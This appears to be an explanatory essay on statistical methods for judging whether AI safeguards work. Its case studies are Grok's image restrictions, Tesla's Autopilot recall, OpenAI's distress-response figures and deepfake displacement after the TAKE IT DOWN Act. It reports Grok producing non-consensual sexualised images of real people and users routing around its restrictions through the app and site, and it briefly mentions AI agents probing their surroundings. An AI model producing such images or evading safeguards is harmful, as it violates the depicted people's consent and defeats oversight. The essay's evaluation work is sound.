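The last column shows how strong a confounder must be to make the result statistically insignificant, and even a weak one would be enough. Being stuck could plausibly double or triple an agent's tendency to look around, so the link between curiosity and probing is suggestive at best.

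Economists often judge hidden confounders by comparing them with measured ones. Emily Oster's method, published in 2019, uses the change in an estimate when the analyst adds controls. As *Electoral Crime Under Democracy* (2019) explains, a stable estimate is reassuring only in proportion to how much the controls improve the regression's ability to explain the outcome. In a simple form, the corrected estimate is

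b₁ − δ × (b₀ − b₁) × (Rmax − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

Here b₀ and b₁ are the estimates without and with the controls, and R₀ and R₁ are the shares of variation in incidents that each regression explains. Rmax is the share that the regression with controls would explain if it also included the hidden factors. δ compares how strongly the hidden and measured factors are linked to adoption, and analysts often set it to 1, which assumes the links are equally strong.

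In the earlier example, adding a capability score with a reliability of 0.8 moved the estimate from +0.552 to +0.088. The share of variation explained rose from 0.518 to 0.753. Only capability and safeguards affect incidents in that example, so Rmax is 1. If δ is also 1, the corrected estimate is

0.088 − (0.552 − 0.088) × (1 − 0.753) / (0.753 − 0.518) = −0.40

This equals the true effect, because the unmeasured part of capability biases the estimate in the same way as the measured part. Real analysts have to choose δ and Rmax without knowing either. Assuming an Rmax of 0.9 would have given an estimate of −0.20. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) notes that δ depends on variables nobody has observed. If the main hidden factor were the developer's carefulness, which raises adoption but lowers incidents, δ would be negative, and setting it to 1 would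 move the estimate in the wrong direction.

### Comparing each organisation with itself

Some confounders hardly change over time, such as a company's attitude to risk or the freedom of a country's press. With several years of data, an analyst can remove them by comparing each company or country only with itself. Economists call this adding fixed effects. The regression subtracts each company's average from its figures, which removes anything constant.

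Company fixed effects do not remove the bias from capability growth, because capability grows within each company. If a developer releases a stronger model every year, with stricter safeguards and more incidents each time, safeguards and incidents will still be correlated. Fixed effects can even increase the bias by removing useful differences in adoption.

In the original confounding example, the slope was +0.55. Suppose half of capability's variance of 1 is growth within companies, but three quarters of the 0.2 variance in other influences on adoption comes from lasting company policies. Fixed effects then leave variances of 0.5 and 0.05, and the slope becomes

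−0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.64 × 0.5 + 0.05) = −0.4 + 1.08 = +0.68

Each unit of safeguards now appears to raise incidents by 98% instead of 74%, though it still actually cuts them by 33%. Adding a separate effect for each year would remove the growth that all companies share. But a company whose models improve faster than its rivals' may also add safeguards faster, and that difference would remain.

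Another common precaution is to compare this year's incidents with last year's safeguards, so that the incidents can't have prompted the safeguards. But a forecast of risk could still have prompted them, as it did with Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4.

Suppose a developer correctly foresees next year's risk, r, and adds half a unit of safeguards for each unit of it:

s (last year) = 0.5r + v

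y (this year) = −0.4s + r

If r and v are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the slope is −0.4 + 0.5 / 1.25, which is zero. A safeguard that cuts incidents by 33% therefore appears to have no effect, even though the analyst used a one-year lag.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) combines fixed effects with a one-year lag to test whether digital government made AI failures less visible to the public in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database recorded any incident for a country in a given year, and the main predictor was a United Nations index of online public services.

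When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a recorded incident the next year was about 10 percentage points lower. The coefficient was −1.004 with a standard error of 0.498, which is not quite significant at the 5% level with so few countries. The result was significant at that level in an alternative model, but that model used only six countries because the others had incidents either every year or never. Niu found no clear relationship between the index and incidents per head.

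Niu treats the database as a measure of visibility because its entries depend on public reports. A government that prevents failures and one that conceals them could leave the same record in it. Niu gives two examples of harm that took a long time to surface: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both countries scored very highly for digital government.

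The most likely hidden confounder is growth in the use of AI, which may accompany better online services and leads to more incidents. This growth would push the coefficient upwards, so the true association may be more negative than −1.004. The correction for time could bias the coefficient downwards. Niu allows for a steady yearly trend, but recorded incidents surged in 2023. If online services improved more slowly around then, the coefficient could be negative even if those services had no effect on visibility.

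### When the outcome includes the safeguard

One study appears to find a very large benefit from internal monitoring, a safeguard that companies can adopt today. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched reports of 480 incidents for evidence that organisations had met various legal and voluntary standards. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of the incidents, and journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had found the other 456.

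The reports contained evidence of at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring duty for 87.5% of the internally detected incidents and 5.3% of the others. (The sample starts in 2020 and the EU adopted the Act in 2024, so for many cases this means behaviour that the Act would later require.)

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined compliance. They judged whether an organisation had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light, so internal detection counted as evidence of monitoring. The difference was much smaller (95.8% against 58.1%) under a voluntary US framework, which they assessed on five provisions, only one of them about monitoring.

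The most likely hidden confounder is general diligence. A well-run company probably monitors its systems and also investigates failures, keeps records and answers questions from the press, which would make monitoring look more valuable than it is. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that companies may fix many problems before the public hears of them, so the 24 incidents may come from unusually well-governed organisations.

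An E-value measures only how vulnerable a result is to confounding. The two EU rates differ by a factor of 16.5, which gives an E-value of about 32. Few hidden traits are anywhere near that strong, so confounding alone is unlikely to fully explain the difference. The E-value does not account for an outcome that partly includes the safeguard, or for the way cases entered the database.

The outcome here is also compliance rather than harm. All 480 cases are incidents, so we can't use them to determine whether monitored systems have fewer incidents. To find out, researchers would need to list deployed systems before any incidents occurred, record which had monitoring, and count later incidents in the same way for both groups.

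## Before-and-after studies of a single safeguard

Two developers that look alike can differ in ways nobody has measured. A before-and-after study avoids this problem by following a single system before and after it gets a safeguard, so the developer and the main uses of the product stay much the same. The analyst still has to estimate how many incidents would have occurred in the later months without the safeguard.

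### Projecting the earlier trend

If the record is long enough, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to incident counts from the months before the safeguard, extend it into the months after, and treat the gap between the extended trend and the actual counts as the safeguard's effect.

Suppose a chatbot has 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 incidents in its first six months. A filter is added at the start of month 7, and the next three months have 17, 18 and 19 incidents. The monthly average has risen from 15 to 18, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes the filter look harmful. But if the earlier trend had continued, those three months would have had 22, 24 and 26 incidents, an average of 24. Compared with that trend, the filter cut incidents by 25%.

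A regression does the same calculation:

incidents = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − 7)

Here t is the month number, and D is 0 before the filter starts and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the earlier trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in trend. In the example, a is 8, b is 2, c is −5 and d is −1. The filter prevents five incidents in its first month, six in its second and seven in its third.

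The estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued without the filter. If the developer released a stronger model in month 7 that would have caused 30 incidents a month without the filter, then the filter prevented 12 a month, twice the analyst's estimate.

The shape of the trend also matters, because the use of AI products often grows by a percentage each month. Suppose incidents start at 10 and grow by 20% a month, and a filter that has no effect is introduced in month 7. Incidents average 36 over months 7 to 9. An analyst who fitted a straight line to the first six months would have predicted 30, and would conclude that the filter had raised incidents by 21%. It is hard to tell a straight line from a curve with only six noisy monthly counts.

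### Acting after a bad month

Many companies add a safeguard soon after an unusually bad month, and this timing alone can make the safeguard look effective. Suppose incidents average 4 a month with no trend. By chance one month has 8, and the company responds with a filter that does nothing. The company should still expect 4 incidents the next month, a fall of 50%.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme month is partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. If incidents occur independently, about one month in 20 has 8 or more, so the month after an extreme one has fewer than 8 about 95% of the time. If a company adopts a useless filter after such a month, the filter will therefore almost always appear to work.

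Because companies add safeguards in response to incidents, safeguards look harmful in comparisons across many systems but helpful when an analyst compares one system's worst month with the next.

If the company instead compares the new month with the previous twelve, including the bad one, the expected baseline is 4.33 incidents and the false improvement shrinks to 8%. Leaving out the bad month removes the false improvement entirely. But if the bad month was the start of a real rise, for example because users had just discovered a new way around the model's refusals, leaving it out would hide the increased risk and could make a useful filter look useless. The count of 8 is the same whether the rise was real or due to chance, so the company has to check whether the incidents have a common cause.

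### Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026, X restricted the images that people could make with Grok, the chatbot made by its owner, xAI. Users had been replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok's public account to undress the person or put them in a bikini, and the account posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Musk's post may not have been the only cause, since X had also added a feature for editing images directly on the platform in late December, according to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*.

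X took two main steps. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the block also covered paying users.

The number of harmful images is the total number of images multiplied by the share that are harmful. A paywall mainly reduces the total, while a block on certain requests mainly reduces the share.

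AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the images in a sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. The first figure comes from Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026). Bouchaud collected 20,000 of the account's images, classified them with one of Google's Gemini models, and checked 100 by hand.

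The fall had appeared by the time X announced its block, but some form of the block may well have been running for days by then. X said in its statement that it had already "implemented" the measures, and the European Commission had spoken of "additional measures" by X before that. X had also promised action against illegal content on 4 January. If X switched the block on only when it announced it, the block could not have affected images made on 13 January.

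The paywall could also have lowered the share, because it changed who was making images. Verified users, whose status generally comes with a paid subscription, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards, as AI Forensics found. Suppose each group kept its habits and nobody new subscribed. For the paywall to explain the whole fall, verified users must have been making images of people in minimal attire less than 10% of the time all along. The share among everyone else, u, then follows from the original 53%:

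0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × u = 53%, so u = 65%

Unverified users would have had to make such images at least six times as often as verified ones. That seems unlikely, and it would be easy to check by splitting the December sample by type of user.

Other factors may also have contributed to the drop. Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend of 10 January. The craze may have been fading, and people who wanted explicit pictures may have moved to Grok's own site. An unannounced filter still seems the most likely main cause, because changing tastes seem unlikely to explain a drop of more than 40 percentage points in about two weeks. Daily figures for the share would help separate the explanations. A sudden drop on 9 January would point to the paywall, and one on 12 January would point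 to a filter.

Volume is harder to judge because Conger and colleagues give no count of images for the days after the paywall, though they write that it significantly reduced the number. If verified users had kept making as many images as during the surge, and nobody new had subscribed, volume would have fallen by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53% to 10%, so the number of such images would have fallen by about 96%.

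The same hypothetical volume, about 970,000 images in nine days, is roughly three times the level in December, before Musk's post. Neither December nor the surge is a good guide to what would have happened without the paywall. Requests to undress people were already escalating during December, as AI Forensics notes, so the number of images might have kept growing even without Musk's post. The surge was extreme and would probably have died down somewhat anyway.

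The definition of a harmful image also affects the result. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted images of men and children, put the sexualised share at 65%. Comparing that 65% with AI Forensics' later figure of under 10% would exaggerate the improvement, because AI Forensics counted something else. Its category may also have missed some of the harmful images that remained after the block. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

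None of these figures cover Grok's own website and app, where the restrictions on X did not apply. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that people could still make pictures in the app without a subscription. According to *Grok’d*, an analysis by CIR, which investigates online abuse, the website required no login or bank card, and a CIR staff member used it to alter a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini.

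After X announced its block, users could still get around the restrictions through the site and app. Guardian reporters used the app to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping, and could then post the videos on X (Diciu, *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*). On 19 January, AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. But the next day, Grok refused to make a sexual image for Desmarais's own outlet, Euronews (*Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*).

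This shows that people could move their requests to the site or the app, but not how many did. To measure displacement, an analyst would need daily counts of such images made there before and after the paywall, but the 2,000 conversations come from a single date.

Reuters tested the Grok chatbot twice, as NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* describes. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was random. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. Both rounds also came at or after the announcement, so neither is a proper baseline.

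IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED had found explicit deepfakes of celebrities and a politician among the public creations of Grok's image tool. The safeguards therefore did not prevent all such images, though they could still have prevented many.

Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that xAI suspend its image tool, on X and in the standalone product, until it could demonstrate that its safeguards prevented sexualised deepfakes. The company refused, but BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that it agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the safeguards work. These reports would be much more useful if they used one definition of sexualised deepfakes and gave their volume and share separately for X, the website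 and the app.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

The Grok figures at least include a rough count of exposure. After Tesla changed its Autopilot software in a December 2023 recall, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, could count crashes but did not yet know how far the updated cars had driven.

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and judged 467 relevant. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which the driver had apparently misused the system, and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla then recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of which could receive the remedy as a software update.

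The remedy had five parts. Tesla enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs off highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With this setting on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably when it might otherwise have kept going at speed with nobody steering.

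In April 2024, less than five months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy, of the same three types as the earlier crashes.

| Crash type | Relevant crashes before the recall | Crashes with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
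| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The fall from 467 crashes to 20 doesn't show that the remedy worked, because the 467 accumulated over a longer period and the two counts come from different stages of investigation. The 20 crashes don't show that it failed either, since nobody would expect a larger warning on a screen to prevent every crash.

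Whether 20 crashes is many or few depends on how far those cars drove. Suppose, for illustration, that Autopilot had one relevant crash per 10 million miles before the recall. If cars with the remedy then drove 100 million miles on Autopilot, we would expect 10 crashes at the same rate, so 20 would mean the rate had doubled. If they drove 400 million miles, we would expect 40, so 20 would mean the rate had halved.

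Even if we knew the exact mileage, the margin of error would be wide. A count of 20 random events is compatible with an underlying average of about 12 to 31. If we had expected 20 crashes without the remedy, the data would be consistent with anything from a 39% cut to a 54% rise.

The mix of crashes hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about the remedy's effect. If the remedy had greatly reduced one type and left the others alone, that type's share should have fallen, but chance could hide the fall in a small sample. For example, if the remedy halved the frontal crashes and did nothing about the rest, a sample of 20 crashes would still contain nine or more frontal ones about 10% of the time. A remedy that reduced all three types equally would leave the mix unchanged however well it worked.

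In a May 2024 letter, NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla for the missing exposure data: monthly mileage with Autopilot in use from January 2021 until the recall, and weekly mileage afterwards, separately for cars with and without the remedy. With those figures and comparable crash counts, an analyst could calculate monthly crash rates, fit a trend to the three years before the recall, and check whether the rate fell below that trend afterwards.

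That analysis would still have to account for differences in the remedy from car to car. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update, and drivers could change it at any time, even while driving. Suppose one driver in ten turned it on and it prevented half the crashes it was meant to prevent. Crashes of that type would fall by only 5% across all the cars, even though the setting would be quite effective for those who used it. NHTSA therefore also asked for the number of cars with the setting on in each week.

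Tesla also kept changing the software. It adjusted the sensitivity of the extra monitoring added in the recall, and it released updates that were not part of the remedy to reduce crashes on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes. A study that ran for a year after the recall would combine the effects of all these changes, while one that stopped before the later updates would have very few crashes to analyse.

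NHTSA's tests are more informative than the 20 crashes about one part of the remedy, the timing of the warnings. With the driver-facing camera covered, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The tests don't show whether the other changes prevented crashes.

NHTSA does not appear to have published any document closing or upgrading the inquiry, so it may still be open. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles (98.8%) as having received Tesla's update, but this figure does not show whether the update has reduced crashes.

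### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

AI developers can measure their own products in far more detail than outsiders can, and some publish the results. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the new model with earlier ones using estimates of how often answers in real conversations fell short of OpenAI's guidelines, automated tests on difficult conversations, and psychiatrists' and psychologists' judgments of answers.

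| Topic | Fall in undesired answers, real conversations | Automated tests | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The decreases in the automated tests are calculated from the scores OpenAI published. On psychosis and mania, for instance, the share of answers that met its guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so the share that didn't meet them fell from 73% to 8%.

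The columns measure different changes. The first two compare the October model with earlier versions of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, so another panel might have produced somewhat different figures.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement on two of the topics. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each give bad answers to 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally safe.

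Part of this is regression to the mean. A model that answers a prompt badly once may answer it well on the next attempt by luck. OpenAI ran the August model on the new tests after building them. If the model generated fresh answers, this would remove the effect of luck, but not the bias from choosing prompts on which the earlier models were persistently weak.

OpenAI's older tests, which predate the August model, show smaller reductions in unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers fell by 47%, from 12.6% to 6.7%, on requests that showed an intention to self-harm, and by 44% on requests for self-harm instructions. These topics differ from psychosis and emotional reliance, so the comparison is only suggestive.

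The estimates from real conversations avoid that problem because nobody chose the conversations for the old model's mistakes. But OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so we can't tell how much the model contributed by itself. It also published a single percentage for each topic, without the weekly figures that would show whether undesired answers were already becoming less common before October.

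The conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when something is so rare. If a new detector picked up more of the mild cases, which are easier to answer well, the share of bad answers would fall even if the model had not changed.

All of these figures measure answers, which are a surrogate for harm, and OpenAI did not report what happened to users after their conversations. OpenAI also used its own guidelines for what counts as a good answer both to train the model and to grade it.

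OpenAI expects its measurement tools to keep changing and cautions that future results may not be comparable with past ones. It could make them more comparable by keeping a random sample of conversations from each month, with users' consent, and regrading every sample whenever it changes the grader. Conversations in an interrupted time series would then at least be graded by the same standard before and after each safeguard.

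## Comparisons with activity the intervention did not target

The craze for undressing people with Grok might have faded even without X's restrictions, and figures for Grok alone can't show by how much. Similar activity that the restrictions didn't cover could serve as a comparison group and suggest what would have happened anyway.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a company releases a stronger chatbot everywhere on the same day but turns on a new filter only in Canada. Researchers count incidents per million sessions in Canada and Australia.

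| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (filter) | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Australia (no filter) | 80 | 130 | +50 |

If Canada's rate would also have risen by 50 without the filter, it would have reached 150. It reached only 120, so the filter prevented 30 incidents per million sessions. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one change from the other:

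effect = (120 − 100) − (130 − 80) = −30

The two countries can start at different rates, but they must be on parallel trends, meaning that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the filter. Whether the trends are parallel depends on whether change is measured as an amount or a percentage. Australia's rate rose by 62.5%. If Canada's would have risen by the same percentage without the filter, it would have reached 162.5, and the filter prevented 42.5. The researchers have to decide whether a stronger model raises both countries' rates by the same amount or by the same percentage.

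The comparison also assumes that the filter has no effect in Australia. Suppose fraudsters blocked in Canada connect through Australia instead and cause 10 more incidents per million sessions there. Australia's rate then rises by 60, and the estimate becomes −40. If the two countries have equal numbers of sessions, the filter prevents a net 20 incidents per million Canadian sessions (30 fewer in Canada, offset by 10 more in Australia), which is half the estimated reduction.

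Finally, the comparison requires that nobody react before the filter starts. If Canadian fraudsters rush to use the chatbot before then and raise the pre-filter rate to 110, the estimate is again −40.

Researchers often check whether incidents in the two groups followed the same trend before the safeguard, but this check can miss a developer that acted on a forecast. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows when the groups would have kept following the same trend without the safeguard. The unobserved reasons for adoption must not predict how incidents would have changed. This may hold if a company adopted because of its lasting attitude to risk, but not if it accurately forecast growing danger. Researchers who make no assumption about why developers adopted must instead assume that every developer's incidents would have changed by exactly the same amount.

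A comparison group doesn't remove regression to the mean either. If a company adds a useless filter after a chance month of 8 incidents instead of its usual 4, and a comparison company stays at 4, we should expect an estimated effect of (4 − 8) − (4 − 4) = −4 incidents a month. In the simplest case that Ghanem and colleagues consider, this bias depends on the earlier gap between the groups and on how much of that gap would have disappeared anyway. A comparison company that had an equally bad month would therefore be a better choice. When Ghanem and colleagues reanalysed a job-training programme, using a randomised experiment as the benchmark, adjusting for participants' characteristics reduced both the earlier gap and the bias.

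### When developers adopt at different times

Safeguards usually spread from one developer to the next. Researchers often analyse this kind of adoption with a two-way fixed effects regression, which has fixed effects for developers and years. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) shows that this regression can give an estimate with the wrong sign even when trends are parallel.

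Their example, adapted to AI developers, shows why. Suppose two developers would each have 100 incidents a year without a filter. One adopts a filter in year 2 and keeps improving it, so it prevents 10 incidents that year and 40 the next. The other adopts a filter in year 3, and it prevents 10 incidents that year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 100 | 90 | 60 |
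| Late adopter | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The regression averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, the early adopter's incidents fall by 10 while the late adopter's stay the same, which gives the correct effect of −10. Between years 2 and 3, the regression compares the late adopter with the early adopter, which already has the filter. The late adopter's incidents fall by 10 and the early adopter's by 30, so this comparison gives −10 − (−30) = +20. The average is +5, so the filter appears to increase incidents even though it reduced them at both companies.

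*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a later survey by the same economists, reviews estimators that avoid such "forbidden comparisons". These estimators still give the wrong answer if the early adopter installed its filter because it faced the most risk. Suppose its incidents would have risen to 130 in year 2 without the filter, while the late adopter's stayed at 100. The filter prevents 10, so the early adopter has 120. The comparison is permitted because the late adopter has no filter yet, but the resulting estimate is that the filter added 20 incidents.

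Random adoption dates would solve this problem. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that the standard estimate is then an unbiased measure of a weighted average of the effects.

Laws requiring age checks on pornography sites are a good example of staggered adoption outside AI. Twenty-five US states have passed them since 2023, and Pornhub blocked access in most of those states. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) compares people in each newly affected state with people in states where Pornhub had not yet shut down or never did. This avoids forbidden comparisons with states already affected. The data come from a panel of about 550,000 internet users and include visits through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

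Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but total time on adult sites fell by only 8%. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top 25 sites, about 50 were already on sites that ignored the laws, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 10 stopped. An analyst with figures only for Pornhub would have greatly overestimated the effect. The panel contains only adults and misses private browsing, so the split may differ for the children the laws were meant to protect.

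*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* also found displacement. Three months after the laws passed, Google searches for the main compliant site had fallen 51%, while searches for a non-compliant one had risen 48.1%. These percentages have different bases, so we can't subtract one from the other to find the net change. Brown and colleagues point out that Google's location data can't properly capture people who use a VPN.

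### Building a comparison from several donors

When an intervention affects a single forum or country that no other unit closely resembles, researchers can build a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of unaffected "donor" units that matches the affected unit's past. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose a law affects one forum after week 3. A mix of 60% donor 1 and 40% donor 2 matches the forum's weekly posts exactly through week 3.

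| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor 1 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 110 |
| Donor 2 | 130 | 120 | 125 | 130 |
| Synthetic control | 100 | 120 | 110 | 118 |
| Affected forum | 100 | 120 | 110 | 150 |

The gap in week 4 is 32 posts. This equals the law's effect if the mix would have kept matching the forum without the law, and if the law didn't affect the donors.

Researchers use placebo tests to judge whether a gap is unusual. They pretend that the law applied to each donor in turn, build a synthetic control for that donor from the others, and divide the average squared error after the law by the average before it. If the affected forum has the largest ratio among the ten units, its p-value is 1/10, which is the lowest possible with nine donors, however large the gap.

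### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and MrDeepfakes

The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn.

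In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) treated the vote and the shutdown as one intervention and counted weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. One site was 4chan, an anonymous forum. They withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors. For each category likely to contain deepfakes, they built a synthetic control from other sexual content on the same site. They also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had posted nothing in the previous two months.

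| Category | Outcome | Average weekly gap | Placebo p-value | Lowest attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
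| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The gaps equal roughly half of average weekly posts in Website A's category, a third in 4chan's and a ninth in Website B's AI category. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms and did not suppress it.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since five of the seven outcomes ranked first in their placebo tests. But the 4chan result is weak by itself. The researchers mark it as significant because 0.100 was the lowest p-value it could reach, but if the ten boards were interchangeable, the requests board would still rank first one time in ten.

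An outage also took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after the outage ended. Posts on the requests board had been below the synthetic control before the outage and quickly rose above it after the vote. The outage affected the donor boards too, which reduces the problem, but people with unanswered requests may have returned sooner than others. A backlog is unlikely to explain a gap that averaged 3,294 posts a week over 23 weeks, but it makes the speed of the rise poor evidence about the vote. The board is a good place to look for demand because 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for sexual deepfakes, often of the poster's girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

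On Website A, deepfake posts began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore repeated the analysis with a start date of 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risks under the UK's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts a week, but the squared error was 635 times as large after the start date as before it, compared with 79 times for the April date. The ratio would rise like this if the change began around March, because the earlier start date removes the first weeks of divergence from the pre-start period.

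The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to the British law. The test can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out another cause in March. A more informative check would use a false start date in January, before any of these events. A gap after that date too would suggest that deepfakes were already growing faster than the donors.

The Act also covers real intimate images, and some donor categories may contain them. Website A's donors include material from paid platforms such as OnlyFans. If the Act discouraged people from posting real images without consent, it lowered the synthetic control and exaggerated the gap.

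The study does not test the whole Act. According to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*, the criminal penalties applied as soon as President Trump signed the Act in May 2025, but platforms had a year to build their removal systems. The duty to remove images within 48 hours began on 19 May 2026 (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*), eight months after the study period ended. Hindi also describes research showing that X removed AI-generated nude images far faster when people reported them under copyright law than under X's own policy. A legal duty to remove images may therefore achieve more than the vote did, at least on sites that comply; Website A appears to ignore removal requests.

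### Displacement or better image generators

Each site's outages and changes in popularity affect the donor categories too, but better image generators do not. A new generator makes deepfakes easier to produce but does little to help people copy photographs from Instagram. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how people have adapted openly released image models into tens of thousands of variants for making nonconsensual sexual images, and are now doing the same with video models. Anyone can now make such an image from a single photograph within minutes.

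This growth alone could produce a result like the one on Website A. Suppose a deepfake forum starts with 1,000 posts a week and grows by 2% a week because the tools improve, while its donors stay level. A mix of level donors is also level, so the best synthetic control is a flat line at the forum's average over the 25 weeks before the vote, about 1,280 posts. Over the next 23 weeks the forum averages about 2,060, a gap of nearly 780 a week, although neither the vote nor the shutdown had any effect. The forum's squared error is about 20 times as large after the vote as before it, while the donors' errors hardly change, so the forum ranks first and gets the lowest attainable p-value.

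Website A partly fits this pattern, because its deepfake posts were below the synthetic control in November and December and clearly above it by mid-April. But the error there grew 79-fold, which suggests a sharper change than steady growth. A popular new tool or an influx of users could cause such a change.

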